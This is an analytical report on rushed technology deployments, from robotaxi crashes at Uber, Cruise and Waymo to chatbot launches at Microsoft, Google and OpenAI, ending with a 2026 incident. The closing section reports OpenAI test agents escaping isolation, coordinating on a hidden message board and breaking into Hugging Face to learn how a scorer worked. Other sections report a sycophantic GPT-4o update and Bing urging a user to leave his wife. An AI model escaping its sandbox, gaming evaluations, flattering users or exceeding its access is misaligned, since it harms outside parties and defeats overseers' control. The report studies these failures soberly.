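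On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. According to a reconstruction in Fortune (2024), its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision. The car therefore tried to pull over to clear the road, which is sensible after a minor collision. It moved forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath it, and she suffered serious injuries.

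California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the morning after it happened. Cruise staff played, or tried to play, a video of the dragging for officials but did not mention it aloud. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly.

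The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a misunderstanding of Cruise's duty to be open with them. It found no deliberate deception, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The lawyers based that conclusion on Cruise's documents and interviews with 88 employees and contractors, and did not interview the regulators who felt misled.

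The firm did not list haste among the causes. But Cruise had asked it to examine what the company told officials, and its mandate excluded the safety of Cruise's cars and operations, so the omission is not evidence that Cruise was taking its time. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that people inside the company blamed a culture, led by chief executive Kyle Vogt, that put speed ahead of safety. They may have been right, but they spoke after the permit suspension, when employees had a reason to blame Vogt.

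The lawyers did record one decision in which executives appear to have overruled a safety measure. The day after the crash, members of the safety and engineering teams asked about taking the cars off the road. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, said no. Cruise kept its driverless service going in San Francisco for three more weeks, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a crash. No one else was dragged in those weeks, so the decision did no known harm, but the executives could not have been sure of that at the time.

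It is less clear that haste caused the crash itself. The sequence of events was unusual, and nobody has shown that Cruise planned to test for it and then cancelled the test. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise's leaders were fixated on correcting false news reports that their car had caused the original collision. A company that has told the public its cars are safer than human drivers has a lot to lose from such reports. Hype may therefore have damaged Cruise's honesty about the crash more than its preparation for crashes.

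The concealment probably hurt Cruise more than the crash alone would have. Fortune (2024) reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission investigated Cruise and that its management was removed. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

### Waymo's slower expansion

Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, also made large promises. In March 2018 it announced that it would buy up to 20,000 Jaguars over the next few years, enough for about a million trips a day. In November 2026 its whole fleet was providing roughly 70,000 trips a day.

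Waymo also said it would launch a robotaxi service in the Phoenix area by the end of 2018. It opened a paid service there that December but kept employees behind the wheel as safety drivers, whereas Uber had removed its second operators before its own deadline. Waymo did not offer driverless rides to the general public until October 2020.

Waymo's own analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the company found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The company chose the comparison, and estimating how often people crash on the same kinds of streets takes some judgement. But the true human crash rate would have to be less than a fifth of Waymo's estimate to erase the difference, and an error that large seems unlikely.

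The figures are weaker evidence about deaths. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so 270 million miles of ordinary driving would produce only about three. An average over all of Waymo's driving can also hide a serious weakness in one setting, such as roadworks on a freeway.

On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reported that the cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and that one had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. The DMV called this "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said no collisions or injuries had resulted. According to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026), Waymo then also stopped commercial freeway rides in other states,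 where the order did not apply, and said it would continue testing with trained specialists on board. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas before it paused them, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). That is consistent with a cautious expansion. But the pause was Waymo's second on freeways that year, so it had resumed carrying passengers on freeways before its cars could handle them reliably. The resumption would count as a rushed deployment if someone at Waymo had argued against it and been overruled. Coverage of the pause does not show that this happened, and the company may have believed it had fixed the problem.

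### Why the companies behaved differently

The public expected driverless taxis from all three companies, and all three announced ambitious plans, so hype alone cannot explain why their conduct differed.

Weak regulation made Uber's conduct easier. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company had refused to apply for a permit. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, which required no application or safety plan. The Board listed Arizona's insufficient oversight as a factor in the crash. But Waymo was testing in Arizona under the same rules, and Cruise and Waymo later operated in San Francisco under the same regulator. Regulators stopped Cruise in 2023 and kept Waymo off California's freeways in 2026, but both times they acted after something had gone wrong.

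Each company's position in the race fits the facts better. Uber was far behind and cut its precautions, as race models predict for weak competitors. Waymo was ahead and could miss its own targets without falling behind. Cruise was closer to Waymo than Uber had been but still had to catch up.

The effect of a company's funding is difficult to separate from the effect of its rank among competitors. Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, earned enormous profits from advertising and could wait. Uber was losing billions of dollars a year, and its self-driving team had recently come close to being shut down. GM was profitable, but it had given investors revenue targets for Cruise with specific dates. At all three companies, the consequences managers faced for being late seem to have been the important factor, and those consequences were usually minor at Waymo.

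Leadership still mattered, because somebody at Uber chose to remove the second operator and somebody at Cruise refused to ground the cars. After Business Insider published an investigation of Uber's self-driving unit, Khosrowshahi told employees "we have screwed up" (Business Insider, *'We have screwed up'*). Uber then created a safety department, put two people back in each car and limited its tests to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. It was still behind Waymo and losing money at the time. A company in a weak position could therefore take these precautions, at least once a death had made the danger of leaving them out obvious.

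Three companies are too few to separate these causes, and Waymo's success may make its early decisions look wiser than they did at the time. Its lead could have allowed it to be careful, but being careful could also have kept it ahead, since neither Uber nor Cruise recovered as a robotaxi developer after its crash. A hyped company can also fail without a comparable safety scandal, as Argo AI did in 2022. It had a billion dollars from Ford and a similar deadline, and it closed when its backers lost patience.

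## Chatbot launches from 2022 to 2025

A company can offer a chatbot to millions of people without buying vehicles or applying for a permit, and it can replace a faulty version overnight. An early launch is therefore much cheaper than for the self-driving car companies, and usually less dangerous. Between 2022 and 2025, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each released a chatbot despite misgivings among their employees. The early failures mostly embarrassed the companies. Since then, bereaved families and state governments have sued OpenAI, and some of the plaintiffs blame deaths partly on a hurried launch.

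### ChatGPT and Google's "code red"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. More than a million people tried it within days, as Carpenter reported in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?* (2022). Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, reported in February 2023 that OpenAI's executives had worried about a rival releasing a chatbot first, and that staff got ChatGPT ready in 13 days by adapting a model they already had. Public excitement can hardly explain that rush, because few people outside the industry were waiting for a chatbot.

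Google had done much of the research behind the technology, and in 2020 it announced a similar chatbot, Meena. It judged Meena too risky to release, according to three people quoted in Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation from April 2023. After ChatGPT appeared, Google's priorities changed over nine days. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) describes how Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, decided to prepare a range of AI products immediately. Kent Walker, its top lawyer, had to persuade the executives who reviewed new technology to give up their usual caution.

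Jen Gennai, the head of Google's Responsible Innovation group, told her staff that Walker had said at a meeting with executives that AI was the company's priority, asked for their concerns and said "Let's get in line". Some of the executives answered that they would keep their safety standards.

9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT* reported that Google's managers declared a "code red" and moved teams onto AI products. Google also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harm, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), while Meta employees circulated memos urging their company to approve AI products faster.

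Gennai told her group in December that some compromises might be necessary. Google scored products on several measures before release. Engineers still had to reach 100 per cent on child safety, but on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, she suggested that 80 or 85 per cent might be enough because there might not be time to reach 99. The figures come from *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), Insurance Journal's reprint of a Bloomberg investigation. Companies seldom put a number on how far they will lower a standard. Lowering the requirement from 99 to 80 raises the allowed shortfall from one point to twenty, but it is impossible to say how much more biased a product would be without knowing what the score measured.

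### Microsoft's Bing

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine and opened it to a limited group of users. About nine months earlier, ethicists and other employees had warned in several documents that the technology behind it could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Some later argued that a search engine was a particularly bad place for a program that sometimes made things up. Microsoft broke up most of its Ethics and Society team in October 2022 and laid off the remaining members in March 2023. Natasha Crampton, who led the company's work on responsible AI, said that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics and that experts from across the company had contributed to Bing.

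Most of these warnings were objections to the product itself, or at least to putting it in a search engine, more than to its launch date. Another month of tests would not have settled whether chatbots weaken critical thinking, for example. The warnings at Uber were different because employees there objected to the removal of a particular precaution.

Microsoft had also done a good deal of testing. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the company began red-teaming GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the chatbot, in late summer 2022, deliberately trying to make it produce harmful answers. Microsoft then red-teamed Bing itself in numerous rounds, and kept a waiting list to learn from a smaller number of people first.

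In a long conversation, Bing told Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. GeekWire reported that he was so unsettled he could not sleep. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, said that after 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive or adopt a tone its designers had not intended. Microsoft thought that long conversations confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. The post also reported that 71 per cent of users had given Bing's answers a thumbs-up.

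Microsoft fixed the problem by keeping conversations short. In another post titled *The new Bing & Edge*, it announced a limit of five exchanges per session and 50 per day. The limit was crude but easy to impose, and a similar one at launch would have prevented most of the trouble.

Microsoft argued that it could not improve such a product "solely in the lab", which is true of rare faults. If a fault appears in one conversation out of 10,000, then 1,000 test conversations have about a one-in-ten chance of revealing it, while a million real ones will reveal it about 100 times. But Bing's fault became likely in long conversations, so testers could have looked for it in an afternoon. Either they did not have enough long conversations, or they did and nobody acted on the results. Roose lost a night's sleep over Bing's odd replies, but there is no sign that they injured anyone.

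### Google's Bard

Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, the day before Microsoft's event. In an advertisement, one of Bard's answers credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but the Very Large Telescope in Chile had taken those in 2004. Reuters noticed the mistake on 8 February, just before Google held its own event. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by as much as 9 per cent that day, and the company lost $100 billion in market value, as Coulter and Bensinger reported in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*.

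Gil Luria, a software analyst, blamed the telescope error on Google's scramble to catch up. He may be right, but checking one sentence about a telescope takes a few minutes, so even a hurried team could have caught it. A Google spokesperson said the error showed the importance of rigorous testing, which the company was starting that week with outside testers. The advertisement therefore went out before those tests began.

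The lesson for Alphabet's managers from the $100 billion fall in its market value is less clear. Investors also disliked the event, at which Google did not explain how or when it would build Bard into its search engine. The fall was a reason to take more care if investors were reacting to the mistake, but a reason to hurry if they thought Google was falling behind. Microsoft's shares rose 3 per cent on the same day, which suggests that fear of Google falling behind was at least part of the cause. In either case, shareholders bore the loss, and the error about the telescope did not hurt anyone who read it.

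Employees who tested Bard before its public release found more worrying errors. One said Bard's instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another said its advice on scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee called Bard "worse than useless" in an internal group and wrote, "please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people saw the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

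In March two AI product reviewers in Gennai's group recommended that Google block the release of Bard. According to people familiar with the process, Gennai removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks. Google released Bard to some users on 21 March and called it an experiment.

Gennai disputes part of this, saying that the reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment should go ahead, that she had added risks to their list, and that a group of senior leaders had made the decision. But in her version too, the reviewers could not stop the launch. Both investigations depend heavily on unnamed employees, some of whom had reason to resent the company, but her replies confirm that she changed the document and that senior leaders made the decision.

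Bard therefore fits the definition of a rushed deployment better than most of the earlier cases. Google's own reviewers thought it was not ready, and senior managers went ahead during a campaign to release AI products faster. But some employees thought the checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

Neither investigation found that anyone had crashed a plane or drowned because of Bard. Few people would have asked it such questions in an emergency, and Google had limited the release and added disclaimers. Bard's launch is good evidence that pressure can override a safety review, but not that the launch caused injuries.

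### A working product and a mistaken belief

Google was responding to a rival's working product. By early 2023 ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and some of them were asking it questions they would otherwise have typed into Google. The danger to Google's main business might turn out to be smaller than its managers feared, but they could worry about it without overestimating what chatbots could do.

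The public could check claims about ChatGPT by trying it. The management researchers Anna Brattström and Hassan Hamadi analysed 200,000 posts on X from ChatGPT's first five months. *Don't believe the GenAI hype* (University of St Andrews, 2026) reports their conclusion that users taught one another what ChatGPT could and could not do, and that the wildest predictions disappeared as they learned. The study covered people who posted about ChatGPT, and executives deciding on launch dates may have learned more slowly.

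At least one Microsoft executive had inflated expectations about the race. In March 2023, Sam Schillace wrote to colleagues that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about "things that can be fixed later". He thought that when technology shifts, the first company to release a product wins in the long term just because it started first, and that the difference is sometimes "measured in weeks". Google's history was already strong evidence against this, since it had entered the search business after several competitors and beaten them.

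Later events did not support him either. In December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" of his own because Google's Gemini was catching up with ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025). Google had started weeks or months late but was a serious threat three years later. OpenAI was also hoping to raise another $100 billion, so it had to satisfy investors as well as compete with Google. In his memo, Altman promised a new model the following week, which shows urgency but not that OpenAI cut its testing.

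Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, tried OpenAI's newest model and decided during the summer of 2022 that the technology was ready. He pushed every product team to adopt it. This was before there was any public excitement about chatbots, so ChatGPT's success cannot have started Microsoft's project, though competition may have made its last few months more frantic.

Google's decisions on Meena and Bard make a better comparison than Uber and Waymo, because the same company made both decisions. Google held back Meena when no rival had a popular chatbot and released Bard once one did. By then the models had also improved, and Google had pushed out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the leaders of its ethical AI team, soon after the Meena decision. Still, the timing of the code red makes competitive pressure by far the most likely explanation for the change.

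### From six months of testing to a few days

OpenAI said it spent about six months testing GPT-4 and making it safer before releasing it in March 2023. Microsoft said it began red-teaming in late summer 2022, which is consistent with this. But Bing's users had been talking to GPT-4 since February, about five weeks before the official release, so the model they first used had been tested for less time.

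GPT-4o, which could process speech and images as well as text, came out on 13 May 2024. That July the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week. Florida's lawsuit against the company makes the same claim in more detail. According to PPC Land's (2026) summary of the suit, OpenAI had planned to release the model later in the year but moved the launch to the day before Google was due to announce new versions of Gemini. The company cut months of planned safety work to about a week, the summary says, and managers overruled staff who demanded more time. The complaint quotes an employee who said that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, and that "we basically failed at the process."

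That quotation first appeared in the Post, so the newspaper and the lawsuit are not independent sources on this point. OpenAI told the Post that it had not cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

If the allegation is right, the pressure to launch would have come from wanting public attention, which is closer to hype than Google's reasons for releasing Bard. A one-day lead gives a company no time to improve its product or sign up many customers. Its main value is press coverage, because reporters would compare Google's announcement with a model people had already seen. But OpenAI's managers could have wanted that attention and still had an accurate idea of what GPT-4o could do.

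In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, down from several months. Some testers had less than a week for o3, a model designed to work through problems step by step. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had balanced speed and thoroughness well. Microsoft's tests of Bing show how automation can save time. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might turn harmful, and a program simulated the user to produce many such conversations. GPT-4 then labelled the harmful ones using guidelines that people had checked. A team could repeat this after every change to the product, whereas people would have needed far longer to read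 as many conversations.

Calendar time is a poor measure of how much testing a company does. Fifty people working a 40-hour week put in 2,000 hours, about the same as two people working full-time for six months. Computers can run many tests at once, and a company that has tested several similar models can reuse some of its tests.

But extra staff and computers cannot shorten every step. A team that finds a fault has to retrain the model or add a safeguard, then check that the change worked and caused no new fault. Outside experts need time to learn how a new system behaves. A study of whether people become emotionally dependent on a chatbot over two months takes at least that long. Automated tests also tend to check for problems that somebody has already thought of, while the GPT-4 tester recalled capabilities that people discovered only after a long time with the model.

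A short testing period is most worrying when it leaves no time to act on the results. If OpenAI would not have delayed the GPT-4o launch even after a bad result, the tests were more a record of the risks than a safeguard. The launch party does not prove this, since OpenAI could have cancelled it. But the allegation that managers overruled requests for more time would be serious even if the testers worked very efficiently.

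Long testing does not guarantee that problems are fixed before launch. Testers had worked on GPT-4 for roughly five months when Bing's chatbot launched, but they either missed the model's bad behaviour in long conversations or failed to get it fixed.

### The update that flattered people

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI introduced an update to GPT-4o that made it too eager to please, which the company calls sycophancy. Besides flattering people, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of what went wrong.

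OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring possible answers and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

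An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer gets 8 from the main signal and 5 from users, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80 per cent of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5, and training favours flattery.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran its standard tests of behaviour and of abilities such as mathematics and coding, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it. But people tend to like flattery, so this test was unlikely to catch a fault that came partly from training the model on users' preferences.

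OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although its staff had discussed the risk and its researchers were studying related problems. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify flattery as the problem. Managers chose to rely on the favourable numbers over these impressions, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

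Its staff watched the first reactions for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In an earlier explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

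OpenAI does not mention a deadline or a rival in its account, which is the only detailed one. A company has some reason to blame faulty measurements rather than haste, but the account is believable because this was a routine update that OpenAI had not planned to announce. Another month of the same tests would probably have produced the same favourable results. It would have been much more useful to write a test for sycophancy, which OpenAI said afterwards it was adding. It also promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good, and to try some updates on volunteers first.

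The quick withdrawal partly supports iterative deployment, OpenAI's policy of learning from gradual releases, because users revealed the fault within days and the company could reverse the update. However, OpenAI had released it to all ChatGPT users in two days, which is hardly gradual, and people who acted on bad advice that weekend could not undo their decisions so easily.

### Launches that waited

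AI companies have also delayed releases for safety, sometimes to their own disadvantage. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, had a working version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to test it further and partly because it feared starting a race. It released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous. In June 2024, OpenAI postponed a new voice feature for GPT-4o by about a month. It said it was improving the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content, though it also needed to prepare its computers for millions of users.

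In July 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would delay an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, to allow more time for safety tests. OpenAI released it in August. Altman pointed out that a company cannot take back such a model once people have copies. This probably explains much of the difference from GPT-4o, which OpenAI could change on its own computers at any time. The same managers faced strong competition in both years, but they seem to have taken more care when they could not correct a mistake later.

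Outsiders have reason to treat these announcements with some caution, since safety testing sounds like a better reason for a delay than an unfinished product. But a delay gives testers more time even if the company's motives are mixed. These cases also make it hard to argue that competition always leads companies to release a model as soon as it works.

### The Raine and Florida lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the chatbot helped him plan his death instead of firmly directing him to people who could help, and that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market before testing it properly. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, arguing that Raine had misused the product and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. In June 2026, PPC Land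 reported that the wrongful-death suits against the company were still pending.

On 1 June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman personally. He accuses them of putting "speed to market and commercial gain over user safety" in his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The complaint has ten counts, including negligence, defective design and collecting data from young children without their parents' consent. It cites Raine's death and a 2025 shooting at Florida State University by a gunman who had exchanged more than 200 messages with ChatGPT before the attack. OpenAI responded that it trains its models to be safe, according to eWeek's *Florida Sues OpenAI Over Child Safety Concerns*.

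Most of Florida's suit does not depend on haste. A company could fail to check children's ages for years without being in a hurry. Only the allegation about GPT-4o's week of testing concerns haste, and connecting that week to a death is difficult for two reasons.

GPT-4o had been available for eleven months when Raine died. If OpenAI skipped a necessary test in May 2024, it could have run the test in any later month. It also made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the first year. A hurried launch may have put a dangerous product on the market, but it cannot explain why the product was still dangerous almost a year later. To explain that, the plaintiffs need to show that OpenAI neglected the problem for a long time, which is a different and possibly more serious accusation.

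Another difficulty is that the missing weeks of testing may not have covered long conversations with distressed users. The tests the Washington Post described were meant to find catastrophic risks, such as help with making weapons. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that the safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about harm done by malicious users. It also tested answers to questions about suicide, but a good answer to one question does not show how a model will respond after weeks of conversation with the same distressed teenager. In August 2025 the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Bing had shown a milder form of this weakness in February 2023, so OpenAI had plenty of warning that long conversations needed separate tests.

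Florida also says that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to be sycophantic, while OpenAI says the sycophancy was an accident of training. Internal messages could show which account is closer to the truth. If managers knew that flattery kept people using the product and left it in for that reason, the desire for revenue would be enough to explain their decision, without hype or a race.

Much of the Florida case has been about which court should hear it. OpenAI moved it to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). In September the federal court sent it back to state court (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). Later that month Florida asked for a temporary order to keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent safeguards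 (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026).

Eight more states filed coordinated suits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that many of the claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta over social media. California sued in November over a break-in by OpenAI's agents.

Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reported that, in three suits over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI has argued that a chatbot's maker is not liable when a criminal uses factual information and that ChatGPT is not legally a product. If judges accept the second argument, claims that depend on ChatGPT being a defective product could fail before any court examines how long OpenAI tested GPT-4o or who asked for more time.

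## Frontier AI companies in 2026

In the most serious accident at an AI company in 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. The accident, which happened in July, did not involve a product launch. California sued OpenAI over it in November. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, also rewrote safety promises and accepted new restrictions that year. Hype can explain these events only if expectations of AI were inflated. Those expectations seem to have been mostly accurate about what the models could do, too optimistic about how soon businesses would profit, and quite possibly too high about what investors would earn.

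### What the models can do

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the frontier developer Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

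AI models improved quickly on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of hard questions from many academic disciplines. The best model scored 8 per cent when Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent for Fable. Fable could use tools, which may have inflated the gain a little, but the rise is so large that better models probably account for most of it.

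Anyone who predicted in January 2025 that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis within two years went well beyond the evidence, so the prediction was hype even though it came true. A similar prediction about another famous problem would have much better support now.

Unlike most work, however, theorems and exam questions have definite answers. IBM encountered this difference when it applied Watson, its quiz-winning computer, to cancer care. The recent results justify high expectations for problems whose solutions people or computers can verify. They are weaker evidence that a company can safely leave an AI agent unsupervised, and the break-in at Hugging Face is evidence against it.

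### What businesses gain

In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, and that share had stopped growing. A Gartner survey found that only 22 per cent of organisations had scaled AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach. About 11 per cent of respondents did not know what their own function, such as finance or marketing, had spent on AI in 2025.

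These figures measure something different from what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows, though they look poor beside it. Firms need time to reorganise their work around a new tool, and McKinsey's respondents answered before the autumn's models came out. A firm that cuts its costs with AI may also have to pass the savings on to customers if its competitors do the same, which leaves its profit unchanged even though the technology works.

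Low figures are evidence of hype only if someone promised higher ones. A vendor who tells customers that most of them will see higher profits within a year is claiming more than these surveys support, but the surveys are not evidence against a vendor who claims only that its model can solve difficult mathematical problems.

### What investors expect

Gartner (2026) warned in October that more than $3.5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure could be exposed to impairment by the end of 2030 if AI providers kept spending at their current pace. An asset is impaired when it is worth less than its owner's accounts show, and the owner has to write off the difference. Gartner calculated that the owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover announced spending and financing costs and earn a 12 per cent return. That would be more than $2 trillion a year if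 spread evenly over the four years from 2027.

Investors can be right about a technology and still lose money because customers arrive late. In a hypothetical case, a company spends $10 billion on a data centre whose chips last five years. To earn a 12 per cent annual return, it must make about $2.77 billion a year after running costs. If customers come two years later than planned, it makes that amount for only three years, for a total of $8.3 billion, which is less than it spent.

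Gartner's warning is a conditional forecast from a firm with a mixed forecasting record, but many investors also had doubts that autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5 per cent, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026) that an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

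Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributed the sell-off to worries about financing and returns, and about whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. A political obstacle to construction makes chip companies less valuable even if investors had judged the technology correctly. The fall therefore shows that investors lowered their expectations, but it doesn't prove that the earlier prices were based on hype.

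Inflated financial expectations seem the most likely kind of hype to lead to a rushed release, because a company that has borrowed to build data centres needs revenue by particular dates.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, during an internal test of how well the agents could find and exploit security flaws. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype "not intended for release", according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use by late August, played a smaller part.

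OpenAI asked METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated on an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

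Some of the test's tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, but expected the automated scorer to detect it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198, out of 898, that none of the company's models had ever solved. The scorer did not run the check the agents were trying to evade, so the attack did not improve their scores.

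OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face earlier, according to a timeline that combines the company's account with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's Fortune article, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
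|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used a message board and reached the internet without permission | One team noticed |
| 27 June | Moved through OpenAI's network | Staff received an alert and decided the evaluation could continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | The security team repaired it, and evaluations resumed |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board | Nobody in charge noticed |
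| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nobody in charge noticed |
| 17 July | Were working their way into OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe |
| 19–20 July | Gained control of part of OpenAI's research computers | An alert led investigators to the agents, and OpenAI began stopping the evaluations |

The agents gained control of at least one of Hugging Face's servers, ran commands on 40 others and downloaded four private code repositories. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported Hugging Face's finding that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and no other customer-facing material. The harm to outsiders was real but limited. Forlini points out that a similar failure could have worse consequences at a bank or a hospital.

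### The missing safeguards

OpenAI ran the test without many of the protections in its public products because it wanted to measure what the models could do. This is a good reason to remove a filter that stops a model from attempting an attack, since the filter would hide the ability being tested. But OpenAI's monitors only check an agent's written reasoning for signs of trouble, which doesn't make the agent less capable, so the same reason does not explain why they were not running on this test.

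OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had in late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but its investigators had improved that system's monitors with hindsight. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, and they had let the evaluation continue after an alert on 27 June.

The test was a safety step, since OpenAI uses such evaluations to work out which safeguards a model will need before release. A company that skipped them would know less about its own products. But testing a dangerous ability also requires precautions, as Uber's experience on public roads had shown.

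Hype about the models is a poor explanation for the break-in, because OpenAI's mistake was underestimating them. It had tested the isolated environment and expected it to hold, but the agents got out through flaws that nobody at the company knew about. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in ways they were not supposed to, which may have made them more likely to do it again.

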